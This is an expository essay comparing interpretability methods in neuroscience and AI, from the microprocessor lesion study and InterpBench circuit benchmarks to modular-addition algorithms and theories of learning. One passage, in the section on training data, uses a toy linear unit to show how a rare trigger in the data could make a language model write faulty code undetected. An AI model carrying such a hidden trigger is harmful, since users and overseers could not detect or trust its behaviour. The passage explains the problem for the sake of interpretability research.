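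In 2023, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the hidden units of their retinal networks with interneurons recorded in other experiments. They found high correlations, although the networks had been fitted only to ganglion cells. This makes it more likely that the network's middle layers resemble the retina's. It doesn't show that a given interneuron has the role that attribution assigns to its counterpart, since a cell can have the right responses and still have little effect on the burst.

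### Sparse features in recordings

Some researchers apply interpretability methods to neural recordings without first building a model of the animal. Ba and colleagues at Harvard developed DUNL (Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning), a kind of sparse autoencoder for neural activity over time. It describes a neuron's response as a sum of short waveforms, each with a starting time and a strength, and assumes that only a few occur.

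For example, dopamine neurons respond both to how noticeable and to how valuable an event is. Suppose the first response has the waveform 4, 2, 0, 0 over four moments and the second has 0, 1, 3, 1. On a trial where their strengths are 1 and 2, the neuron's activity is 4, 4, 6, 2. DUNL has to infer the waveforms and their strengths from many such trials. It uses a network whose layers correspond to steps of a sparse coding algorithm, so it keeps some of the iterations that an ordinary sparse autoencoder leaves out.

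Ba compares DUNL with principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes data as a sum of parts that can't be negative. These two methods find patterns shared across a set of recordings, but they can't divide one neuron's response on a single trial into local components. DUNL can do this, which is an advantage for studying mixed selectivity, but it doesn't show that DUNL's descriptions are more accurate than those of every alternative.

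The group used DUNL to separate the two parts of the dopamine response, to detect whisker stimulation from the activity of neurons in the thalamus, and to find distinct responses to puffs of odour in the olfactory cortex. A person usually still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones. The dopamine experiments at least allow an outside check, because experimenters can vary the reward size and see whether the strength of the "value" component changes with it.

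### Inside a speech decoder

Brain-to-speech decoders, which turn recordings of brain activity into sound, could help people who can't speak. They work less well when a person only imagines speaking. Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, examined the internals of a decoder to find out why. Their data came from one person with electrodes in the brain, who spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently or imagined saying them.

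The study used *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run of a network into another. Copying a whole layer's activity from spoken sentences into runs on imagined ones improved the decoding, and copying in the other direction made it much worse. However, these results follow almost automatically from the design. The layers run one after another, so once a layer holds the activity for a spoken sentence, every later layer does the same computation as if the person had spoken, and the imagined recording no longer affects the output.

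Replacing part of a layer is more informative. Of the four groups of 16 channels tested in a 64-channel convolutional layer, one was the most effective, and the best channels within it did better than the same number chosen at random. In the recurrent layers, the early to middle part of the sequence mattered most. No single unit was responsible, but small sets of units had a clear effect. Engineers might use these results to adapt a decoder to imagined speech.

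The analysis reveals much less about the person's brain than about the decoder. The decoder learned whatever was useful for producing sound, and its channels may not correspond to groups of neurons. Maghsoudi and Mishra gradually blended the decoder's activity for two kinds of speech, and took the results to suggest that speaking, miming and imagining lie on a continuum. Some of this continuity probably comes from the decoder, because its output changes continuously with its activity. Testing the idea in the brain would require changing neural activity and observing what the person says or imagines.

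### The right answer by the wrong route

All the studies that analyze only the network face the same objection: a model can predict activity correctly without producing it the way the brain does. For example, a single linear unit with weights of 0.68 and −0.04, and no hidden units, would perfectly predict the output of the two-input network whenever the second input is larger than the first, but interpreting that unit would reveal nothing about A and B.

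New inputs can reveal the difference. For the inputs 2 and 1, the original network outputs 1.12 and the linear unit outputs 1.32. An intervention can also reveal it, because silencing B changes the original network's output, while the linear unit has no equivalent of B to silence. But two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different internal circuits. In that case, only measurements or interventions inside the networks can distinguish them.

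The Transmitter illustrates the point with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and also causes headaches. A program might use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. Its predictions would fail if the patients took a painkiller, because that would remove the headaches without changing the drug's effect on dopamine. On this view, a causal explanation identifies the relationships that survive such interventions, and ranking models by how well they predict recordings is not enough to identify them.

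Some evidence suggests that the problem affects current models. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* found that nine network designs predicted fMRI data about equally well. They can't all match the brain's mechanism in every detail. The result may still be informative about what the designs share, such as a series of layers whose units each respond to a small part of the image.

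Serre and Pavlick give two more examples. A model trained on simulated orbits predicted them accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests it had not learned Newton's laws. Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, sometimes did well even without a description of the task. It could rely on regularities in the sequence of choices, which a person who understands the task would not do.

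Kar and DiCarlo (2024) are more optimistic. They argue that a network whose parts are matched to areas of the visual system is already a mechanistic hypothesis, because it takes in images, performs definite computations and makes predictions that experiments can refute. Much of this disagreement is about how detailed a mechanism has to be. A network can be a good hypothesis about which features V4 represents but a poor one about the cells and synapses that compute them. The optimised images tested claims about features, and they worked even though the networks left out most of the cortex's biology.

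Serre and Pavlick accept a weaker version of this defence, that a mechanism found in a network can suggest an experiment even if the brain turns out to work differently. In their example, adding one direction to a language model's activity can turn "good" into "bad", and the same direction produces opposites for other words. If human concepts are organised similarly, the change in brain activity from "good" to "bad" should resemble the change from "hot" to "cold". Researchers could look for this with fMRI or electrodes, and a negative result would be evidence against a similar organisation. A positive result would show a similarity in how the two systems represent meaning, but not how the brain gets from one word to its opposite.

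## Do the shared methods find a mechanism that is already known?

A plausible but wrong account of a system is hard to spot when nobody knows how the system works. Some researchers have therefore tried the methods of neuroscience and interpretability on systems they already understood, including a computer chip and small transformers trained to carry out a given program.

### A chip running three video games

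Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a chip the way neuroscientists study an animal's brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had photographed it under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, which act as electrical switches, and produced a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they treated each game as a behaviour.

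Engineers understand this chip at several levels. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience analyses would lead towards this description.

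For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference. The transistors perform simple operations that any program can use, so none is specific to Donkey Kong, even though by the usual reasoning some of the 186 would count as "Donkey Kong transistors".

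A one-bit adder shows how the mistake can arise. It produces a sum bit and a carry bit, so 1 + 1 gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. If a fault holds the carry at 0, then 1 + 1 comes out as 0, but 1 + 0 is still correct. If only Donkey Kong adds 1 and 1 before its first frame, the fault stops only that game, even though the circuit's function is addition.

The tuning curves were misleading too. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown as examples was directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, because a transistor that switches on more often during a stage with a brighter screen will look tuned to brightness whatever it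 does.

Other analyses found real structure but explained little of how the chip computes:

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "cell types", such as inverters | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Averaging activity over small regions | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
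| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | These signals are real but say little about how the chip processes information |

Most of these analyses relate the transistors to a game, the screen or each other's activity. But the chip is organised around operations that all the games share, and the games themselves are programs in memory. *Neuroscience needs behavior* uses the study to discuss whether we can infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the processors that carry them out.

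Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who expects an adder can look for one. Their simulation depended on a wiring diagram, and they don't dismiss such diagrams, but having every connection and all the activity was not enough to understand the chip.

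### Is a chip a fair test?

A designed chip differs from an evolved brain or a trained network. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. They argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse.

Benster replies in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that a fault in a chip often either crashes the program or does nothing, while brain lesions are more likely to change behaviour subtly. In zebrafish larvae, Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity followed the animal's swimming, and the effects differed greatly from group to group. Destroying one area that researchers thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

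Benster also points out that Jonas and Kording didn't try stimulation. Someone who could set the inputs of a small group of transistors and watch the outputs would soon learn what the group does. For a one-bit adder with two inputs, four tests are enough. They could then move on to larger groups. This answers part of the criticism, but the method requires knowing which parts belong together. Benster accepts that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

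The counterexamples from the chip show that a tuning curve or a lesion alone can't establish a part's function, but they don't show how often such inferences fail in a brain.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed that artificial networks are better than a chip for testing these methods, because they are more like brains and researchers can still observe and change everything in them. Lindsay and David Bau of Northeastern University made a similar case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

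Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, so a method's results can't be checked against a known answer. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and may favour methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expected. She would judge a method by whether its results lead to new experiments that come out as predicted. A method can fail to give an interpretable result, give only an intuition, suggest a definite experiment, or suggest one that succeeds.

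For example, suppose a network classifies digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise components should improve classification. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, because otherwise we only hear about the analyses that worked.

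Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit would reach her highest level, because it correctly predicted the model's errors. But we can't learn from a successful prediction how much of a mechanism an analysis has missed. To measure that, we need a network whose circuit we already know.

### Transformers with a known circuit

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to build it. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, which then carries out exactly that program. But most of this transformer's weights and activity are zero, and it has no superposition, so a method that works on it could still fail on a trained transformer.

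In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained transformers to follow the same programs with more ordinary-looking weights. They used *interchange interventions*, a kind of activation patching that gives one part of a network the activity it would have had on another input. If that part does its assigned job, the output should change as it would in the program.

This requirement alone isn't strict enough. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and we assign the whole calculation to unit A. The network could have an activity of 3x + 2 in A, x in B and −x in C, and output their sum. For x = 1 it correctly outputs 5. Giving A its activity for x = 2 changes the output to 8, which is also correct. But giving B its activity for x = 2 changes the output from 5 to 6, although B isn't supposed to affect the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such changes, so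 that parts outside the intended circuit would stop affecting the output.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the collection's 86 models to compare five methods for finding circuits. Each method ranked the connections, and its score was the probability that it ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | How it selects connections | Result |
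|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter | Among the best |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates each effect from slopes averaged over ten steps | No significant difference from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections it can switch off | Significantly worse than ACDC, but not distinguishable from the integrated-gradients method |
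| Subnetwork probing on units | Learns which units it can switch off | Significantly worse than ACDC |
| Plain attribution patching | Estimates each effect from a single slope | Poor |

About 74 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing on units. The two methods had seemed about equally good in an earlier comparison on a few tasks, including circuits that people had found by hand. Hand-found circuits may be incomplete, so a method could score lower for finding a connection that the researchers had missed.

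The scores measure how well each method ranks connections, not how often it would return exactly the right circuit. On one model, every method except plain attribution patching scored higher than ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues left the explanation for later work.

They describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such small models can't be trusted on large ones. That claim may be too strong, since the slopes in these models were unusually small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. The small slopes could explain why plain attribution patching did badly, and it might do better on a network with ordinary slopes. Success on the benchmark also proves little about large language models, since each test model carries out only one small algorithm.

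Parts outside the known circuits had no effect when Gupta and colleagues replaced their activity with its average, but some did when they set it to zero. The training penalty allows such parts to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes, and this probably explains the difference. Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may also mean that the circuits are not entirely correct.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, lists InterpBench and another benchmark, MIB, as evaluations on fixed datasets. Attribution methods need pairs of prompts, one normal and one altered so that the model should behave differently. According to *CircuitKIT*, good pairs are so hard to make that researchers have largely kept to a standard set of tasks. A method's record on these tasks is therefore limited evidence of how well it will do on a new one.

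### When the rest of the system reacts

A lesion or ablation removes one part and also changes the activity of the remaining parts. This can make the removed part look more or less important than it is.

In zebra finches, silencing a song area disrupts singing at once. If experimenters destroy the area instead, the birds sing badly for a while and then recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive input from the area, so the immediate effect doesn't isolate what the area does.

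To see how this could happen, suppose a cell fires only when its input is above 1.5. It receives a song signal of 1 from one area and a constant input of 1 from another. Silencing the second area leaves an input of only 1, so the song stops, even though that area carried no information about the song. If the cell's threshold later falls to 0.5, the song signal alone is enough to make it fire, and singing returns. Setting a unit to zero in an artificial network can mislead in the same way if later layers depend on the unit's constant contribution.

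In language models, researchers more often face the opposite error, underestimating a component's contribution. After they remove an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. Unlike the finch's recovery, this happens within a single run of the network, without any learning.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the correct word and a later component adds 1, for a total of 4. If we remove the head, the later component adds 3 instead, so the total falls by only 1. If we also hold the later component at its original value, the total falls by 3. Both numbers are correct. The drop of 1 measures how much worse the model does without the head, and the drop of 3 measures how much the head normally contributes directly.

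Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of control when they held the J-space fixed, but experimenters can rarely do the same in a brain. They can compare brief silencing with permanent damage. If a bird recovers after the damage, it can learn to sing without the area, but the area may still have contributed to its singing before.

### From information to mechanism

Hu and colleagues argue more generally that showing a part matters doesn't show what it does. They recommend separate evidence for each of four claims: that information is present, that the system uses it, that a part performs a particular operation, and that the parts depend on one another in a particular way. On the chip, the tuning curves supported at most the first claim. The lesions showed that some transistors mattered, but not that any of them helped perform addition.

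An experiment on mice by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) shows how the later claims can be tested. The mice had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, the activity of neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, predicted what the mouse was about to do. This was true on both sides of the brain, so both sides contained information about the plan.

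To show that the mouse uses this information, experimenters have to change the activity and check that the movement changes accordingly. Even then, the area might only relay a plan that another area holds during the delay.

Li and colleagues briefly silenced the area on both sides of the brain. If the area only relayed a plan held in another area, its activity should have returned soon after the silencing ended, but its activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. This is evidence that the area helps to hold the plan, although it could do so together with another area that loses the plan when this one is silenced.

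They also silenced one side at a time to find out how the two sides work together. The activity was displaced but recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. The silenced side should have lost the plan if each side held it independently, and both sides should have lost it if the plan needed both at once. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the plan and restore it on the other.

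They then recommend repeating the process under other conditions to see which parts of the explanation stay the same. In studies they cite, the algorithms in language models stayed fairly similar during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried them out changed. A description of the algorithm could therefore apply to many models, unlike a list of important attention heads, which would describe one model at one stage of training.

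## Is a network understood once its learning process is understood?

Hu and colleagues look for explanations that apply to many networks in the algorithms that networks run. Other researchers look at the learning process that produces the networks. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that the code for training a network to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. They can teach the code to students, but nobody they know can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that neuroscientists should, at least for now, ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

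Blake Richards and colleagues, a group that included both of them, made a related proposal in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). They proposed explaining a brain area by its architecture, its objective and its learning rule, which are what the designer of an artificial network specifies. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain optimises objectives that differ between areas and change during development.

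The argument runs:

1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. A network trained on a complicated task may have no compact description.
3. Its architecture, objective and learning rule do have one.
4. Researchers should therefore look for understanding there.

### Do trained networks have short descriptions?

Lillicrap and Kording explain the second step with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, and however many rules a player knows, learning the remaining ones would still improve their play a lot. A network that plays Go well has to contain all this knowledge in some form.

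Everyday knowledge is similar. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often carry them and that a balloon in a famous song is red. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system that contains them all can't have a very short description. Lillicrap and Kording add that attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet had stalled at around 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people can't interpret the shrunken networks either.

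The best-known counterexample is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers do it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method the *Clock* algorithm. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is 1 o'clock.

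The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, so it has to add angles by multiplying:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 10 and 3 this gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The matching formula for the sine gives 0.5, and the point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step.

When there are many numbers, one circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With 59 numbers, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.994. The network therefore uses several circles with steps of different sizes, or *frequencies*. With steps of 3, 17 and 44 fifty-ninths of a turn, the right answer scores 3 in total, its neighbours 0.69, and no wrong answer more than 1.94. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and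 colleagues, 2025), Nanda's group found three to eight frequencies and confirmed its account by ablation.

Lillicrap and Kording say that a useful description of a network would let someone write the network without training it. Andrey Gromov did this for modular addition in a network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation function.

Training can also shorten a network's description. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of the network's complexity typically fall at this point, as if a general rule had replaced the memorised examples.

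But Lillicrap and Kording expect good models wherever the world is simple, and mention the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. Short descriptions of networks for simple tasks therefore don't contradict them. One rule gives all 3,481 sums of two numbers modulo 59, and nobody has a comparable rule for recognizing balloons. Stronger evidence against them comes from parts of networks trained on complicated data, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which researchers rebuilt by hand, and the line attractor in networks that classify reviews. Descriptions of such parts cover only some of what a network has learned, so the second step of the argument may well be true of a whole network but false of many of its parts.

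### Is the recipe short, and is it understood?

The training code is short, but it doesn't produce a trained network without data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists data as an ingredient alongside architecture, objective and learning rule, and *Beyond the reducing valve* counts training data as a fourth thing that modellers can vary. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data can't be summarised, since a person who heard all the images and labels read aloud still wouldn't grasp them as a whole. They hope only to understand how a short recipe turns such data into a network.

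A short training recipe can also be hard to understand. Simon and colleagues write that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that nobody knows why optimisers such as Adam consistently outperform simpler ones on large language models. Researchers can measure every weight and gradient during training, but these interact in too many ways for researchers to predict the result. Lillicrap and Kording make the same point about the trained network.

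Nobody has the recipe for the brain. Lillicrap and Kording argue that it can't be longer than the genome, which holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is far more than a few pages of code, but they argue that the genome is highly redundant and that most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably have nothing to do with storing information for the brain. A compact recipe is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

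### One task, two algorithms

Even if we accept the first three steps, the conclusion depends on how much we can learn about a network from the recipe that produced it. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The kind with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm, while the kind with fixed, uniform attention used an algorithm they call the *Pizza*.

The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The average of 6 and 7 is at 195 degrees, close to the rim. Both pairs add up to 1, and both averages lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which slice of the pizza the average is in. This requires absolute values,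 which ReLU units compute easily, but no multiplication of the inputs.

The two algorithms make different errors. The Pizza multiplies the score of the right answer by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 and 0.97 for 6 and 7. This factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the average doesn't distinguish the two pairs, although the answers are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another.

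When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The fixed-attention network was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three. The network with ordinary attention was 100 per cent accurate with three.

These networks had different architectures, and a defender of the learning-first view can argue that architecture is part of the recipe. But Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the starting weights can also lead to a different algorithm, and that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width or the strength of attention varies. Some networks run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. A theory of learning could predict a network's algorithm only if it predicted where these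 switches happen, which Zhong and colleagues found by examining trained networks.

McCracken and colleagues object that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 59 is prime, a network can't split the problem exactly like this. Instead, each unit responds to an approximate group of answers spaced at regular steps around the circle, and the answer is where the groups of many units overlap. McCracken and colleagues found units of this kind in both sorts of transformer and in simpler networks.

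If they are right, different training recipes lead to the same general strategy, which would help anyone trying to build a theory of learning. But knowing the general strategy isn't enough to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. Those errors also depend on whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

### One recipe, two behaviours

A change in the data can matter even when everything else is the same. Suppose a single linear unit has three inputs and learns to add the first two. Its weights change by

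Δw = η × (target − output) × input.

In the first dataset, the third input is always 0, so the update for its weight is always 0, and a weight that starts at 0 stays there. A second dataset contains the same examples plus a few in which the third input is 1 and the target is 5 too high. Training on the second dataset raises the third weight to 5. The other two weights end at 1 with either dataset.

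The two units give identical answers whenever the third input is 0, so no test on ordinary examples can distinguish them. They also have the same architecture, objective and learning rule. The difference is easy to see by inspecting the third weight. In a language model, a rare phrase could cause the model to write faulty code, and this would be much harder to find because it may not be visible in any single weight.

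The recipe is short only if it leaves out the training data, and then it doesn't distinguish the two networks. If it includes the data, it determines the behaviour, given the starting weights and the order of the examples, but a person would have to search an enormous dataset for a trigger without knowing what it looks like.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already described a researcher who knows a network's connections, the dynamics of every neuron, the plasticity rule and every training stimulus. It left open what else this researcher would need to understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording could accept this, because they mainly want knowledge that helps people build and change such systems. For that purpose, knowing how a network learns is often more useful than knowing its weights, but it is much less useful for checking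 what a particular network will do.

### Predicting what a network will learn

The best reply to these objections is that a theory of learning can sometimes predict the contents of a network before anyone looks inside. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed this in 2014 with *deep linear networks*, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them. Such a network can compute only what a single linear layer can, but it learns differently because the update to each layer depends on the weights of the others.

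They solved the equations for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitably aligned starting weights. In this case, a network with two layers of weights learns each independent pattern of association between inputs and outputs separately. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data and a is the strength the network has learned so far, then in suitable units of time

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Suppose a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each of the four has one property of its own, such as flying or bark. The pattern that separates animals from plants has a strength of 1.73, and the one that separates the canary from the salmon has a strength of 1. If both start at 0.01, the first reaches half its final strength at time 1.49 and the second at 2.30, so the network learns the broad distinction first. In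 a network with a single layer of weights, the equation is da/dt = s − a, where a is a pattern's current strength and s is its final strength, and both patterns would reach half strength at the same time if they started from zero.

Simon and colleagues report that ordinary nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. This is a success for the learning-first view, but the prediction depends on the correlations in the data as well as the learning rule. One could probably also predict that a network will learn a rare trigger late, but only if one already knows that the trigger exists. The prediction also doesn't specify which hidden units will carry the distinction between animals and plants, because rotating a linear network's hidden activity and adjusting the output weights to match leaves the output unchanged.

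Modular addition offers a prediction about features in nonlinear networks. Depen Morwani and colleagues proved that Gromov's hand-built solution, which uses every available frequency (29 of them for 59 numbers), gives the right answer the largest possible lead over the wrong ones. Simple networks with one hidden layer do learn all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that a second hidden layer, or a trainable table of input patterns, reduces the number sharply. They then proved that if a network picks m frequencies at random from n numbers, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

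m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance of a lead greater than 10% of the maximum score with 59 numbers, six are enough with 590, and eight are enough with 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. The theorem assumes that units respond in waves, which earlier researchers had found by examining trained networks.

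Simon and colleagues want this kind of cooperation to become normal. They call the theory they hope for *learning mechanics*, and liken its role to that of physics and the role of interpretability to that of biology. The theory would show when the assumptions of interpretability hold, for example that features are directions, and explain why particular circuits form during training. Interpretability would supply the phenomena to explain. They admit that learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and that a theory of large language models is a long way off. Their argument for studying learning therefore also supports continuing to study trained networks, which weakens the fourth step of the original argument.

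### Do minds form similar concepts because they learn locally?

Simon and colleagues also review evidence that networks with different architectures, tasks and even kinds of data learn similar representations, although how similar they are depends heavily on the measure. A proposed explanation on the forum LessWrong starts from the brain and builds on John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*. According to the forum's page *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis is that for most things in the world, a short summary contains everything that matters from a distance, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

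In *Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, Sam and Jan note that people from different cultures can talk about things such as trees without an exact definition, and they think this has something to do with how brains learn. An AI that formed its concepts the same way might understand people more easily. Their argument needs at least three premises: that the brain learns by something like a Hebbian rule, that such a rule extracts the main regularities of its input, and that different minds receive input with similar regularities.

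The second post of *Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, from December 2022, tries to derive the middle premise from the rule

τ Δw = xy − ρw,

where τ sets the speed of learning and ρ the speed at which weights decay. If the weights stop changing, then on average ρw = Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The weights must therefore lie along a principal component, and the post argues that it will be the first.

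The derivation is flawed because the weights generally don't settle at a useful value under this rule. For example, the earlier covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] triples vectors along (1, 1). If ρ is 2, the weights in that direction grow forever, and if ρ is 4, all the weights shrink to zero. They can settle at a nonzero value only if ρ is exactly 3. Oja's rule avoids this problem, so the conclusion about the first principal component would hold if the derivation used that rule instead.

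For neurons that connect to one another, the post derives the connection weights W = C/ρ, which do settle as long as outside input dominates the neurons' activity. These connections amplify what the neurons' inputs have in common. When ρ = 2, they multiply a signal by 1.5 if both neurons share it and by 0.5 if it is opposite in the two.

This is still far from explaining the concept of a tree. A principal component can easily combine things that people distinguish, as it did with the two voices. The post calls its account a first-order approximation of textbook material and leaves the evidence from neuroscience for a later post. Without that evidence, the two posts show at most that similar inputs could give simple neurons similar weights.

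It is also unclear whether local learning explains the similarity. The artificial networks that Simon and colleagues discuss mostly learned by backpropagation, which isn't a local rule, yet many developed similar representations. This suggests that the structure of the data may matter more than whether the rule is local. People also share genes and sense organs, and they correct one another's use of words. Any of these could help to align their concepts. Sam and Jan ask about genetics but don't rule it out.

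*Natural Abstractions* separates Wentworth's claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical description of those abstractions. The Hebbian proposal should be separated from the general claim in the same way, because evidence that systems share concepts would support the general claim without showing that Hebbian learning produced those concepts.

A reader of Sam and Jan's first post suggested looking at how different cultures name living things, which the anthropologist Brent Berlin studied. According to this reader, most cultures without writing have a word for "tree" but none for "plant" or "animal", and they start from such mid-level categories and add broader and narrower ones. If many cultures have a word for "tree", that would fit the hypothesis. But a rule that favours the broadest source of variation would not obviously start with mid-level categories, and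 the deep linear network separated animals from plants first. Words are only indirect evidence of concepts, so a better test would be to train the same network on the same images, once with a Hebbian rule and once with backpropagation, and compare which categories it learns and in what order.
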